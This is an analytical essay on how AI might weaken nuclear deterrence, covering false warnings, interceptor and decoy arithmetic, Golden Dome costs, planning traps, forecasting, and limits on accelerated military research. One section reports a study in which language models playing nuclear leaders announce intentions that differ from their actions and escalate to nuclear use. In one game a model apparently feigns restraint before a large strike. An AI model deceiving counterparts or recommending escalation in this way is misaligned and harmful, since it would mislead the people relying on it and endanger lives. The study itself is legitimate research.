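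Leaders' reactions to a warning also depend on what they already expect. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is 1%, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. Leaders are therefore more likely to hesitate during a surprise attack in peacetime, and more likely to start a war over a false alarm in a crisis.

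False alarms have reached senior officials before. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, got a phone call at night telling him that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling the president when a second call corrected the first. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for a missile launch. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American warning radars, and leaders briefly thought the Soviet Union was jamming them. The 1967 case most resembles a cyberattack, because a disabled sensor can look like the start of a war even if the intruder only wanted to spy. Shanahan accepts that AI could also make warning more reliable, which would reduce the risk of accidents and make a surprise attack harder.

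### The arithmetic of interception

If S warheads survive a first strike and the defence stops each with probability k, then S(1 − k) arrive on average. Pimpale gives a 55% success rate for the American interceptors that protect the whole country. At that rate, 22.5 of 50 surviving warheads would arrive. At 95%, 2.5 would arrive, and the chance of stopping all 50 would still be less than 8%. An even chance of stopping them all would require k to be about 98.6%.

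The defence can raise k by firing more than one interceptor at each warhead. Four interceptors that each succeed 55% of the time would stop a warhead 96% of the time if their misses were independent. The misses might not be independent, because a shared design flaw could make all four fail together. Firing four at each of 50 warheads would also take 200 interceptors, and the United States has 44. If it fired one at each of 44 warheads, it would stop about 24 of the 50 and let about 26 through.

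Decoys would let many more warheads through. The American interceptors work in the midcourse phase, when the warheads coast through space for up to 20 minutes. With no air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each of the 50 warheads travelled with nine perfect decoys, the defence would face 500 objects. With 200 interceptors it could fire at only 40% of them, and about 39 warheads would arrive. Defences near the target can tell decoys from warheads because the atmosphere slows decoys more, but these defences have less than 30 seconds to work and protect only a small area. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse in space, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but barely move a warhead.

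He also expects AI to enable a force of hundreds of interceptor missiles, each carrying tens of kill vehicles, the small craft that collide with warheads. He thinks this force could defend against 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, at least two submarines' full load by his figures. Suppose the defence has 6,000 kill vehicles with today's 55% success rate. Without decoys, it could aim at least 18 at each of the 320 warheads, and almost certainly none would get through. With nine perfect decoys per warhead, it would have fewer than two for each object, and about 75 warheads would get through, or 19 if the success rate rose to 80%. A fully loaded missile has little room for decoys, so the real result would probably lie between these extremes. But software that could reliably recognise decoys would help more than a considerably more accurate kill vehicle.

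### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, a rival can add a missile for $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence spends ten dollars for every dollar of offence. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defence would spend ten cents for every dollar of offence, and building more missiles would be a losing strategy for the rival.

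This assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. With four shots at every object and nine decoys per warhead, the defence would need 40 interceptors for each warhead. They would cost $4 million even at the reduced price, so a $1 million missile with one warhead would again be cheaper than the defence against it. A real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, though, which helps the defence.

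The total cost of deploying an interceptor also has to fall, including the cost of parts that need little design work. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. But each one currently sits in its own $21 million silo, and he doesn't expect AI research to make silos much cheaper. Unless several interceptors shared a silo, the total would fall only from $91 million to about $24 million.

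### Interceptors in space

An interceptor that hits a missile in its boost phase, while the engines are still burning, avoids decoys because the missile hasn't released them yet. This phase lasts only a few minutes and usually takes place over the rival's territory or waters, so the interceptor has to be in orbit nearby. Pimpale proposes a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in low orbit and estimates its cost at about $20 billion.

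Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth continuously, so most of them are out of reach at any moment. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute report, calculate how many a defence would need. In simplified form, and with one interceptor for each missile,

satellites per missile ≈ 4R² sin L / (v × w)²,

where R is the Earth's radius, L is the highest latitude to be covered, v is the interceptor's speed and w is the time it has to reach its target. That time is how long the missile burns minus how long the defence takes to detect it, confirm the threat and release the interceptor. The table applies this to the 110 silos at Hami in western China, with interceptors that travel at 4 km per second. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society considered that speed reasonable.

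| Missile burns for | Delay before release | Interceptor's reach | Satellites per missile | Satellites for 110 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 45 seconds | 580 km | 330 | 36,000 |
| 190 seconds | 30 seconds | 640 km | 270 | 29,000 |
| 190 seconds | 15 seconds | 700 km | 220 | 25,000 |
| 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 280 km | 1,400 | 154,000 |
| 100 seconds | 15 seconds | 340 km | 950 | 104,000 |

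AI could most directly help by shortening the delay, but cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 reduces the number of satellites needed by only about a third when the missile burns for 190 seconds. Lair and colleagues note that a 15-second delay would leave practically no time for a human decision, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch. The rival gains much more by building faster-burning missiles. With a 30-second delay, reducing the burn from 190 seconds to 100 multiplies the number of satellites needed by about five. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that such a missile would be only 5% heavier.

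Pimpale, however, wants to stop a single missed submarine, a much smaller task than stopping a whole silo field. Suppose a Russian submarine in the Arctic fires all 16 of its missiles at once and the defence wants two interceptors within reach of each. The same formula gives about 12,000 satellites if the missiles burn for 190 seconds and 64,000 if they burn for 100. Pimpale expects a submarine to fire about one missile a minute, which would help the defence because satellites in low orbit move some 460 km in that time, so new ones would keep coming into range. His figure of 100,000 satellites is therefore enough for this task.

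The price is much harder to defend. Pimpale allows $100,000 to build each interceptor and another $100,000 to launch it. The lowest estimate that Lair and colleagues found was $1.3 million per interceptor, based on the unbuilt Brilliant Pebbles programme of the 1980s and early 1990s, and they doubt that anyone could build one for that little. At $1.3 million each, 100,000 interceptors would cost $130 billion before launch. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed $22 million per satellite in its May 2026 estimate, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. At that price, Pimpale's constellation would cost $2.2 trillion. Launch accounts for less than 5% of CBO's figure, so cheaper rockets would change it little. Air resistance would also bring each satellite down after about five years, so a fifth of the constellation would need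 replacing every year. Pimpale's $20 billion leaves out that cost.

Even at Pimpale's prices, space interceptors do not invert the cost-exchange ratio against missiles fired together from one place. Each extra missile on the Arctic submarine would require about 770 more satellites, costing roughly $150 million. Interceptors would be more cost-effective against missiles scattered around the world, since the same constellation covers every launch point below its highest latitude.

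### Golden Dome

The United States is already working on such a system, now called Golden Dome. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks from all adversaries, including peers, but the programme's present aims are narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that it would give priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". It is meant to link existing defences by 2028 and add new technology by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

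CBO estimated that a system able to carry out the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60% of that would pay for 7,800 space interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once. That comes to 390 satellites for each interceptor within reach, close to the formula's result. CBO concluded that even this system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

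Guetlein puts the programme at $185 billion over ten years. He told Congress that outside analysts simply scale up the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). His objection has some force, since AI and mass production could make old prices a poor guide, and CBO did not have the actual design. But the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings, and Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein will not put space interceptors into production if they are unaffordable. Without the interceptors, CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion. Funding is also uncertain, because the Senate majority leader indicated in September that the next $18 billion was unlikely. Golden Dome is therefore good evidence that the United States wants these defences, but it gives little reason to expect that they will soon threaten Russian or Chinese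 retaliation.

### A weak strike and a good defence together

Pimpale accepts that no foreseeable defence could stop a peer's intact arsenal, but argues that a defence would only have to stop what remained after a first strike. Suppose the rival has 500 warheads, and the attacker has 200 interceptors that each succeed 55% of the time.

| | Warheads launched | Interceptors per warhead | Warheads that arrive |
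|---|---|---|---|
| Strike destroys 90%, no defence | 50 | none | 50 |
| Defence, no first strike | 500 | 0.4 | 390 |
| Strike destroys 90%, with defence | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| Strike destroys 80%, with defence | 100 | 2 | 20 |

If the attacker would accept up to five warheads landing on its territory, neither the strike nor the defence alone would come close to meeting that limit. Together they would meet it about 98% of the time, assuming that interceptors fail independently and the rival uses no decoys. For an average of five warheads to land, the strike would have to destroy 99% of them without a defence, but only about 88% with it. A modest defence can therefore lower the standard that AI-assisted tracking has to meet.

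The combination is also fragile. If twice as many warheads survive, ten times as many get through, because the defence has more warheads to stop and can fire fewer shots at each. Warheads also survive in groups, since one submarine that the attacker misses can carry a large share of the force. If the rival launched its silo missiles on warning, the attacker's situation would be much closer to the second row.

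### How a rival could respond

The rival's simplest response is to build more warheads. If it doubled its arsenal to 1,000 and the attacker still destroyed 90%, 100 would survive and about 20 would arrive instead of two. To restore its position, the attacker would need 200 more interceptors, which would cost $14 billion at today's price or $600 million at the price Pimpale expects, not counting silos. The attacker would also need to find and destroy another 450 warheads. The rival's cost depends on how it adds the warheads. Putting more on existing missiles is cheap, but it makes each missile a more valuable target.

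A rival can also change its missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's report describes cheap unarmed missiles that would draw interceptors away, and a small motor for each warhead, which would let it leave the missile as soon as the main engines stopped. Russia tested the second idea in 2017. A rival facing space interceptors could also attack the satellites. A 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. Pimpale replies that few such weapons would survive a first strike. That is reasonable for a surprise attack, but in a crisis the rival could fire them before it was struck, and an attack on the satellites might itself start the war.

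Other delivery systems avoid some defences. Russia's new Sarmat missile is meant to reach the United States over the South Pole, away from many American radars and interceptors. Hypersonic gliders manoeuvre too much for midcourse defences, although space interceptors could still hit the rockets that launch them. Gliders are also heavy, so Sarmat can carry only three of them instead of 16 ordinary warheads. Space interceptors could not stop cruise missiles, which stay in the atmosphere, or Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, which travels underwater. Pimpale considers both less threatening after a first strike, because the attacker would probably have destroyed most of the aircraft and submarines that carry them, and because nobody has confirmed that Poseidon works.

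The rival would probably have time to choose among these responses. Pimpale expects a large defence to take three to five years to build and accepts that nobody could disguise it. His case depends on the attacker's AI finding an answer to each countermeasure faster than the rival can deploy it.

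## Out-planning and out-pacing an opponent

Besides helping an attacker destroy or block a rival's weapons, AI could let a state plan further ahead than its rival or act before the rival has time to respond.

In a short passage on computing power, Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a planner can still judge consequences reliably, given limited time, computing power and information. Many operations contain traps, in which an attractive first move turns out badly only after some minimum number of steps. If only one side's horizon is longer than that number, it can set traps that the other cannot avoid. A slightly longer horizon could therefore suddenly expand a side's options, because many traps might become usable at once.

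They also expect traps to spread when a successful one gains a lot and a failed one loses little. If a trap gains 20 points when it works and loses 2 when the rival declines it, it is worth setting when its chance of success exceeds one in eleven.

### A trap five steps deep

Pruet and colleagues give changes in logistics as a classic case. Suppose a government in a dispute at sea can move its supplies to a forward port or keep them at home. Moving them gains the government 2 points at each of the first four steps. At the fifth, the rival can blockade the port, and the government then loses 20 points. Keeping the supplies at home gains 1 point at every step.

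| Steps the planner evaluates | Total from the forward port | Total from staying at home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Forward port |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Forward port |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | Forward port |
| 5 | −12 | 5 | Home |

Looking four steps ahead instead of one only makes the wrong choice look better. The fifth step reverses it.

The trap also requires that the government be unable to turn back by the time it can foresee the blockade. A planner with a four-step horizon can foresee the blockade after the first step. If the planner could then move the supplies back for a penalty of 3 points, it would finish with 3 points instead of 5, a small loss. Many military moves are reversible for a while, so a planner that keeps checking its position can often escape traps that it could not foresee at the start.

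The rival might instead leave the port open, in which case the government would gain 2 more points and finish with 10. The forward port is the better choice if the chance of a blockade is below about 23%. The government therefore has to look far enough ahead to notice the possible blockade and also judge what its rival will do.

### The cost of looking further ahead

Chess provides some evidence that traps are common even when both players are experts. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, define a "soft trap" as a move that gives the opponent a guaranteed way to improve its position by at least a set amount within k moves. In 52% of the 50 grandmaster games they analysed, they found at least one position where a search eight turns deep gave the best move a significantly different value than a search two turns deep did.

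Greater depth takes much more computation, though. In one test, programs that knew only the rules examined about 1,000 positions to look two turns ahead and 200,000 to look six. The deeper program did 200 times the work and scored 66% against the shallower one, where 50% would mean they were equal. If a planner has to consider 30 options at every step, ten times the computing power extends its search by about two-thirds of a step. If it can narrow the options to three, the same increase adds about two steps. A country would therefore gain more depth from AI that can discard bad options than from computing power alone.

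A shallow planner can also sometimes find a deep trap by playing the game out. In one position, a program looking two turns ahead recommended a king move that would have let its opponent trap a rook, a danger fully visible only nine turns deep. But when Ramanujan and colleagues had two of these weak programs play on from that position, the results pointed to the right move. Armed forces can similarly use wargames, which may expose a trap that none of the players could have calculated in advance.

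Looking further ahead can make decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes earlier research on this effect, which is strongest when players have many options, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the planner can score positions only crudely. The effect is not widespread in real games, but it appears in some parts of chess. International crises seem to meet all three conditions, since governments have many options, one incident can change the situation completely, and analysts have no precise way to score the result.

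### Reasoning about the opponent's reasoning

To support the claim that one side could set unavoidable traps, Pruet and colleagues cite Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. This model concerns how many rounds of "he thinks that I think" each player works through. Players who do zero steps of thinking choose at random. Those who do one step choose the best response to random play. Those who do k steps assume that everyone else does fewer, and choose the best response to that mixture. The proportion of players who do k steps is

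f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. An average of 1.5 fits the results of many experiments.

In one of these experiments, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who all expected each other to be rational would choose zero. Real groups average between 20 and 35. With τ at 1.5, the random players average 50, and players who do one, two, three and four steps of thinking choose about 33, 27, 24 and 23. The winning number would be about 22, so players who reasoned their way to zero would usually lose.

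The model supports part of the argument about traps. A player who thinks further can predict those who think less, and the less sophisticated players don't suspect it because they assume nobody thinks further than they do. But the benefit of each extra step shrinks quickly and, as Camerer and colleagues point out, eventually disappears. The model also describes a single simultaneous choice, so it is not evidence about planning over a long series of moves. When the same group repeats the number game, the average falls towards zero as players learn. Nuclear crises are too rare for governments to learn this way, which could leave a less capable side exposed for longer.

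### How accurate each prediction must be

To lead a rival into a trap, a planner has to predict how the rival will respond at each step. If each prediction is right with probability q and the errors are independent, the planner predicts all n steps correctly with probability qⁿ. When q is close to 1, this probability falls to one half after about 0.69/(1 − q) steps.

| Accuracy per step (q) | Steps until reliability halves | Chance of predicting 5 steps | Chance of predicting 20 steps |
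|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.998 | 346 | 99% | 96% |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a planner can predict with the same reliability. Raising the chance of predicting each step correctly from 90% to 99% raises the chance of predicting 20 steps in a row from 12% to 82%, so a sudden gain in options is possible in principle.

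The accuracy a planner needs at each step, q, depends on what happens if the trap fails. In a limited dispute where failure would lose as much as success would gain, a five-step trap breaks even when q is about 0.87. If failure would bring nuclear retaliation, with a loss 100 times the gain, the whole trap must have about a 99% chance of success to break even, so q has to be about 0.998. Better planning is therefore much more likely to win a state small advantages than to make it safe to provoke a nuclear war.

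The formula understates the chance of success for a planner that can correct its mistakes or reach the same goal by several routes, but overstates it if one hidden fact, such as a secret order to a submarine commander, would make every prediction wrong.

In a real crisis, AI could probably predict only routine behaviour with high accuracy. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, warned Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations". A model could learn from thousands of examples how often ships refuel. It would have very few examples of leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, and much of what those leaders knew and intended was hidden from their rivals.

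### Forecasting against human professionals

Forecasting contests offer some evidence about how well AI predicts events in general. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

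The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Good Judgment, a company that sells their predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline dates from 2024. The institute adjusts for this statistically but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and machines answered the same questions in the same season.

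These results show very fast progress, but AI that only matches human professionals does not let a state forecast further ahead than a rival with good analysts. Many of the questions also concern events that the forecast does not affect, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, whereas a government that suspects a trap can change its behaviour to defeat the prediction.

### Simulated nuclear crises

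In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models predict and respond to each other in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

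Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. When players used tactical nuclear weapons, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Some of the games resembled the traps that Pruet and colleagues describe. In one, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. In another, Gemini noted before the final move that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still wrongly predicted only a threat. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this kind of deception or changed its behaviour as the deadline approached.

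GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to reason, so the result suggests how a closing window of opportunity, rather than haste, might affect decisions. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

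The simulation is weak evidence about how states would behave. No real cities were at stake, and Payne's instructions gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant style. The 268 actions come from only 21 games, so they are far from independent. The models' training data probably includes much of the literature on deterrence, which would help explain why their reasoning often resembles Schelling's. The results are better evidence about the advice governments might get from these models, although newer models have since replaced all three.

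Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied such advice more systematically in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. The models recommended nuclear use much less often than these combined figures suggest. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

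The models often gave different answers to the same question, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. This implies that even a rival with an exact copy of the model could predict a single answer at most about 84% of the time on average, and five answers in a row at most about 43% of the time. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation, which a government could reduce. A leader might also ignore the model's advice.

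Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions have no correct answers and that the results do not show that any model is suited to nuclear decisions. Their study shows how much a recommendation can depend on the model, the country being advised and, for some models, the wording of the question, but not whether a leader would follow it.

### Simple policies and resolve

A government does not always need to look as far ahead as its rival. In the port example, keeping the supplies at home earns 5 points whatever the rival does. A government that always chooses the option with the best worst case avoids the trap without foreseeing it, and gives up at most 5 points if the rival would have left the port open. Keeping hidden submarines that retaliate only after a confirmed nuclear attack is a similar policy. A rival's clever planning does little to weaken this policy unless the rival can also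 find the submarines, cut them off or stop their missiles.

Opponents can also exploit caution. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its opponents but lost all four games against other models, because they learned that it would not respond forcefully. In games with deadlines, it became much more aggressive and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that capability without the willingness to use it brings no strategic benefit. Twelve games are too few to establish this, but the results fit the argument that nuclear crises depend on resolve, which Winter-Levy calls the balance of nerves. On this view, a brilliant plan fails if the other side cares more about the dispute and will accept a greater risk of war.

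This reply is strong when vital interests are at stake, but planning can affect resolve. A good planner could break a large demand into steps that are each too small to justify a nuclear threat. It could also arrange a confrontation so that the rival has to take the next dangerous step. A country could therefore lose a series of minor disputes while its nuclear deterrent remained intact.

### Machine planning in the US Air Force's experiments

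The best public evidence on planning speed comes from three US Air Force experiments in 2025, known as DASH. The first reportedly made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff in the second produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute. But a general involved in the programme said not all of the AI's plans would work, and the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

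The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that, after only two weeks of development, the software matched available weapons to identified targets about as accurately as people did. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if the human planners also made many errors.

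In the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and evaluators judged 48% of the plans viable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems took less than a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) concludes that at least one algorithm was both faster and more accurate than the humans. The Air Force did not say how the weaker systems performed. Staff simulated the weather by hand, so the test did not fully cover the kind of mistake that had appeared in the second experiment.

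These experiments show that AI can already outperform people at some kinds of tactical planning, but none tested a long contest against an opponent trying to mislead the planner. A 97% success rate would also be too low for a disarming strike without further checks, since 100 independent plans would all be viable only about 5% of the time.

### When speed helps and when it endangers both sides

Faster planning matters most when planning is a large share of the total delay. Suppose an attacker needs 19 minutes to plan a strike on a moving launcher, and its missile takes another 30 to arrive. With the launcher speed and warhead radius used earlier, the attacker would need about 43 warheads in open country. Cutting planning to one minute reduces this to 17, and cutting it to zero saves only one more warhead. In a conventional operation that takes six hours to carry out, saving 18 minutes of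 planning shortens the whole cycle by only about 5%.

Speed can also give a defender more time to think. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detecting and reporting it takes five, and assessing the report takes ten, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. AI that assessed the report in one minute would give them 24. If the missile took only ten minutes to arrive, they would have four minutes with the AI and none without it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that such gains could allow slower and more careful reasoning in a crisis, and reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning.

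But the article also warns that governments may fear losing a conventional war before they can make a considered nuclear decision. They might then adopt launch on warning or authorize officers in advance to fire nuclear weapons. If both sides use AI to act sooner, it may give neither an advantage, and both will have less time to discover mistakes. Speed is therefore most dangerous when a government believes it must act before its rival. It is most useful if the government spends the time it saves on checking.

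How a state responds to a faster rival depends partly on how well its nuclear forces could survive an attack. According to the article, states confident in their second-strike capability are likely to take fewer risks with AI. A country with submarines that nobody can find has little need to match its rival's speed. If AI also made those submarines easier to find, the pressure to act quickly would grow just as the rival became able to act faster.

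### Whether armed forces would use a better planner

Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that cannot absorb it to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives a similar example from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns even though breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well.

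Armed forces can also trust a system too much. The article cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when other reliable evidence contradicted it. In the third Air Force experiment, a lieutenant who was sceptical at first came to trust the AI tools more, and described some of their output as "80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. Using the tools this way is sensible, but it limits the final plan to what people can check.

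This especially limits the value of planning far ahead. A plan that loses ground for four steps and wins at the fifth will look like a mistake to a commander who can judge only four. The further ahead the software plans, the more its users have to rely on its peacetime record.

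## Accelerated military research and a widening technological lead

A government that would not trust AI to plan a war might still use it to design sensors and interceptors, because engineers can test a design before anyone has to rely on it. Some writers therefore place the decisive capability threshold in research. Pruet and colleagues give four examples of fields where an advance could disturb deterrence: stealth materials, undersea sensing, codebreaking and batteries for unmanned vehicles. AI that was good at science in general could speed up work in all four at once, and a rival would have to counter all the advances simultaneously.

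AI models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. Pruet and colleagues argue that if this continues, whoever reaches one threshold first will be the first to reach many. Military science has depended on large numbers of people, which made it slow, costly and fairly visible to rivals. Rivals might get much less warning of discoveries made inside a data centre.

### The Columbia-class illustration

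Pruet and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Columbia class, twelve ballistic missile submarines that the United States plans to field. If by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster, they write, then before the last submarine first deploys, the science will be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

To check this, let D be the year in which the last submarine first deploys, L the number of years it serves and s the speed-up. By year D, science has reached the level it would otherwise have reached in 2030 + s(D − 2030). The submarine retires in D + L, so science is ahead of its retirement date by

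(s − 1)(D − 2030) − L years.

With s at 10, D at 2040 and L at 40, the gap is 90 − 40 = 50 years, so the arithmetic is right if the last submarine deploys around 2040 and retires around 2080. Each year of delay in deployment would widen the gap by nine years. The result depends mostly on s. With s at 5, science would only just reach the 2080 level in 2040, and with s at 2 it would take until 2055.

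A "year of science" is also an imprecise measure of progress. Even a century of progress in magnetometers would not remove the physical limits on their range, and laboratory knowledge would help locate submarines only after someone used it to build a network of working sensors. The United States could also use faster research to make its submarines quieter and its decoys more convincing. The illustration is most worrying if research accelerates for a rival but not for the United States, but Pruet and colleagues don't specify whose research accelerates.

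### Pimpale's cost argument

Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He bases this partly on the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of the total | How much is cognitive work, in Pimpale's view |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Most of it, apart from propellant, test facilities and hardware |
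| Sales, general and administrative | 21–22% | Almost all |
| Cost of revenues (making and launching what they sell) | 31–51% | Some, such as quality and test engineering |

Research and administration make up about half of the spending at one company and 70% at the other. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of 2 at the first company and 3.3 at the second. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching rockets would also have to drop by four-fifths at the first and two-thirds at the second.

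Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the price of bought components, because that price includes a lot of cognitive work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, and the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales. He expects larger savings in defence, where companies spend more on compliance and on staff with security clearances.

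But this explanation weakens his case for the largest projects. Suppose a company spends $10 million designing and testing a star tracker. If it sells 100, this cost comes to $100,000 per tracker, and AI that cut it by 90% would save $90,000 on each. If it sells 100,000, the cost is $100 per tracker, and the same AI would save $90. Mass production would already have removed most of the cost that AI could cut, and a rival without good AI can use mass production too. AI could still help by finding designs that are easier to manufacture, but these accounts suggest it would lower the cost of prototypes and small batches more than that of a constellation of 100,000 interceptors.

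### Bottlenecks in testing, manufacture and deployment

A similar limit applies to time. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a programme by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole programme speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a tenfold speed-up and to the sensing research in the Columbia illustration.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Speed-up of the whole programme | Years needed for 50 years of progress |
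|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 27.5 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 |

A tenfold speed-up of the whole programme therefore requires AI to speed up every part tenfold, including sea trials. If a tenth of the work still took as long as before, AI would have to do the rest instantly. Pimpale accepts this principle and thinks even infinitely capable AI would stop accelerating a programme once it had to wait for people to run experiments.

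Much of the work in undersea sensing is probably hard to speed up. Researchers have to take instruments to sea in different seasons and places, then check the readings against the known positions of submarines. Simulation could replace some of these trials, and a rich country could run more of them in parallel. But if AI produced ten times as many promising designs, the queue for ships and test ranges would grow.

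Manufacture and launch come next. Putting Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors into orbit, at 50 to a rocket, would take 2,000 launches, or almost two a day for three years. Armed forces then have to test the equipment, train with it and rewrite their procedures. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this usually takes much longer than the technological breakthrough. He expects this to be especially true of a first strike, because an attacker would have to rehearse thousands of steps without provoking the rival to strike first.

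Software largely avoids these delays. Codebreaking is mostly mathematics, and a better program for finding launchers in existing satellite images needs no new satellites. Advances in software would also be hard for a rival to see. Winter-Levy argued that rivals might never notice a state using AI to process intelligence it already collects, whereas they could see and respond to sensors across the oceans or large missile defences. If accelerated research threatens a peer's deterrent, it will therefore probably do so first through tracking, codebreaking or intrusions into command networks.

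### Gradual, abrupt and narrow progress

How long a rival has to respond depends on how AI capability grows as a country puts more resources into it. Pruet and colleagues distinguish three patterns.

Progress may be gradual, as in the view of AI as a "normal technology", a powerful invention whose effects spread only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it. A rival then falls behind a little each year and has time to add decoys, missiles or submarines. Believing that it has this time is stabilising, because drastic action seems less necessary. But gradual progress in AI can still produce a sudden military change. In the earlier example, where an attacker halves its failure rate every year, the chance of destroying all 100 weapons rises from 8% to 53% in two years. Pimpale thinks a country needs at least five years to build new submarines, so a rival would have to respond while the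 chance of a disarming strike was still very small.

If a modest increase in computing power produced a large jump in AI capability, the rival would have no time to build anything new. It would have to rely on what it already had, such as stored decoys, spare communication routes and the option of sending more submarines to sea. It might also see more reason to attack first.

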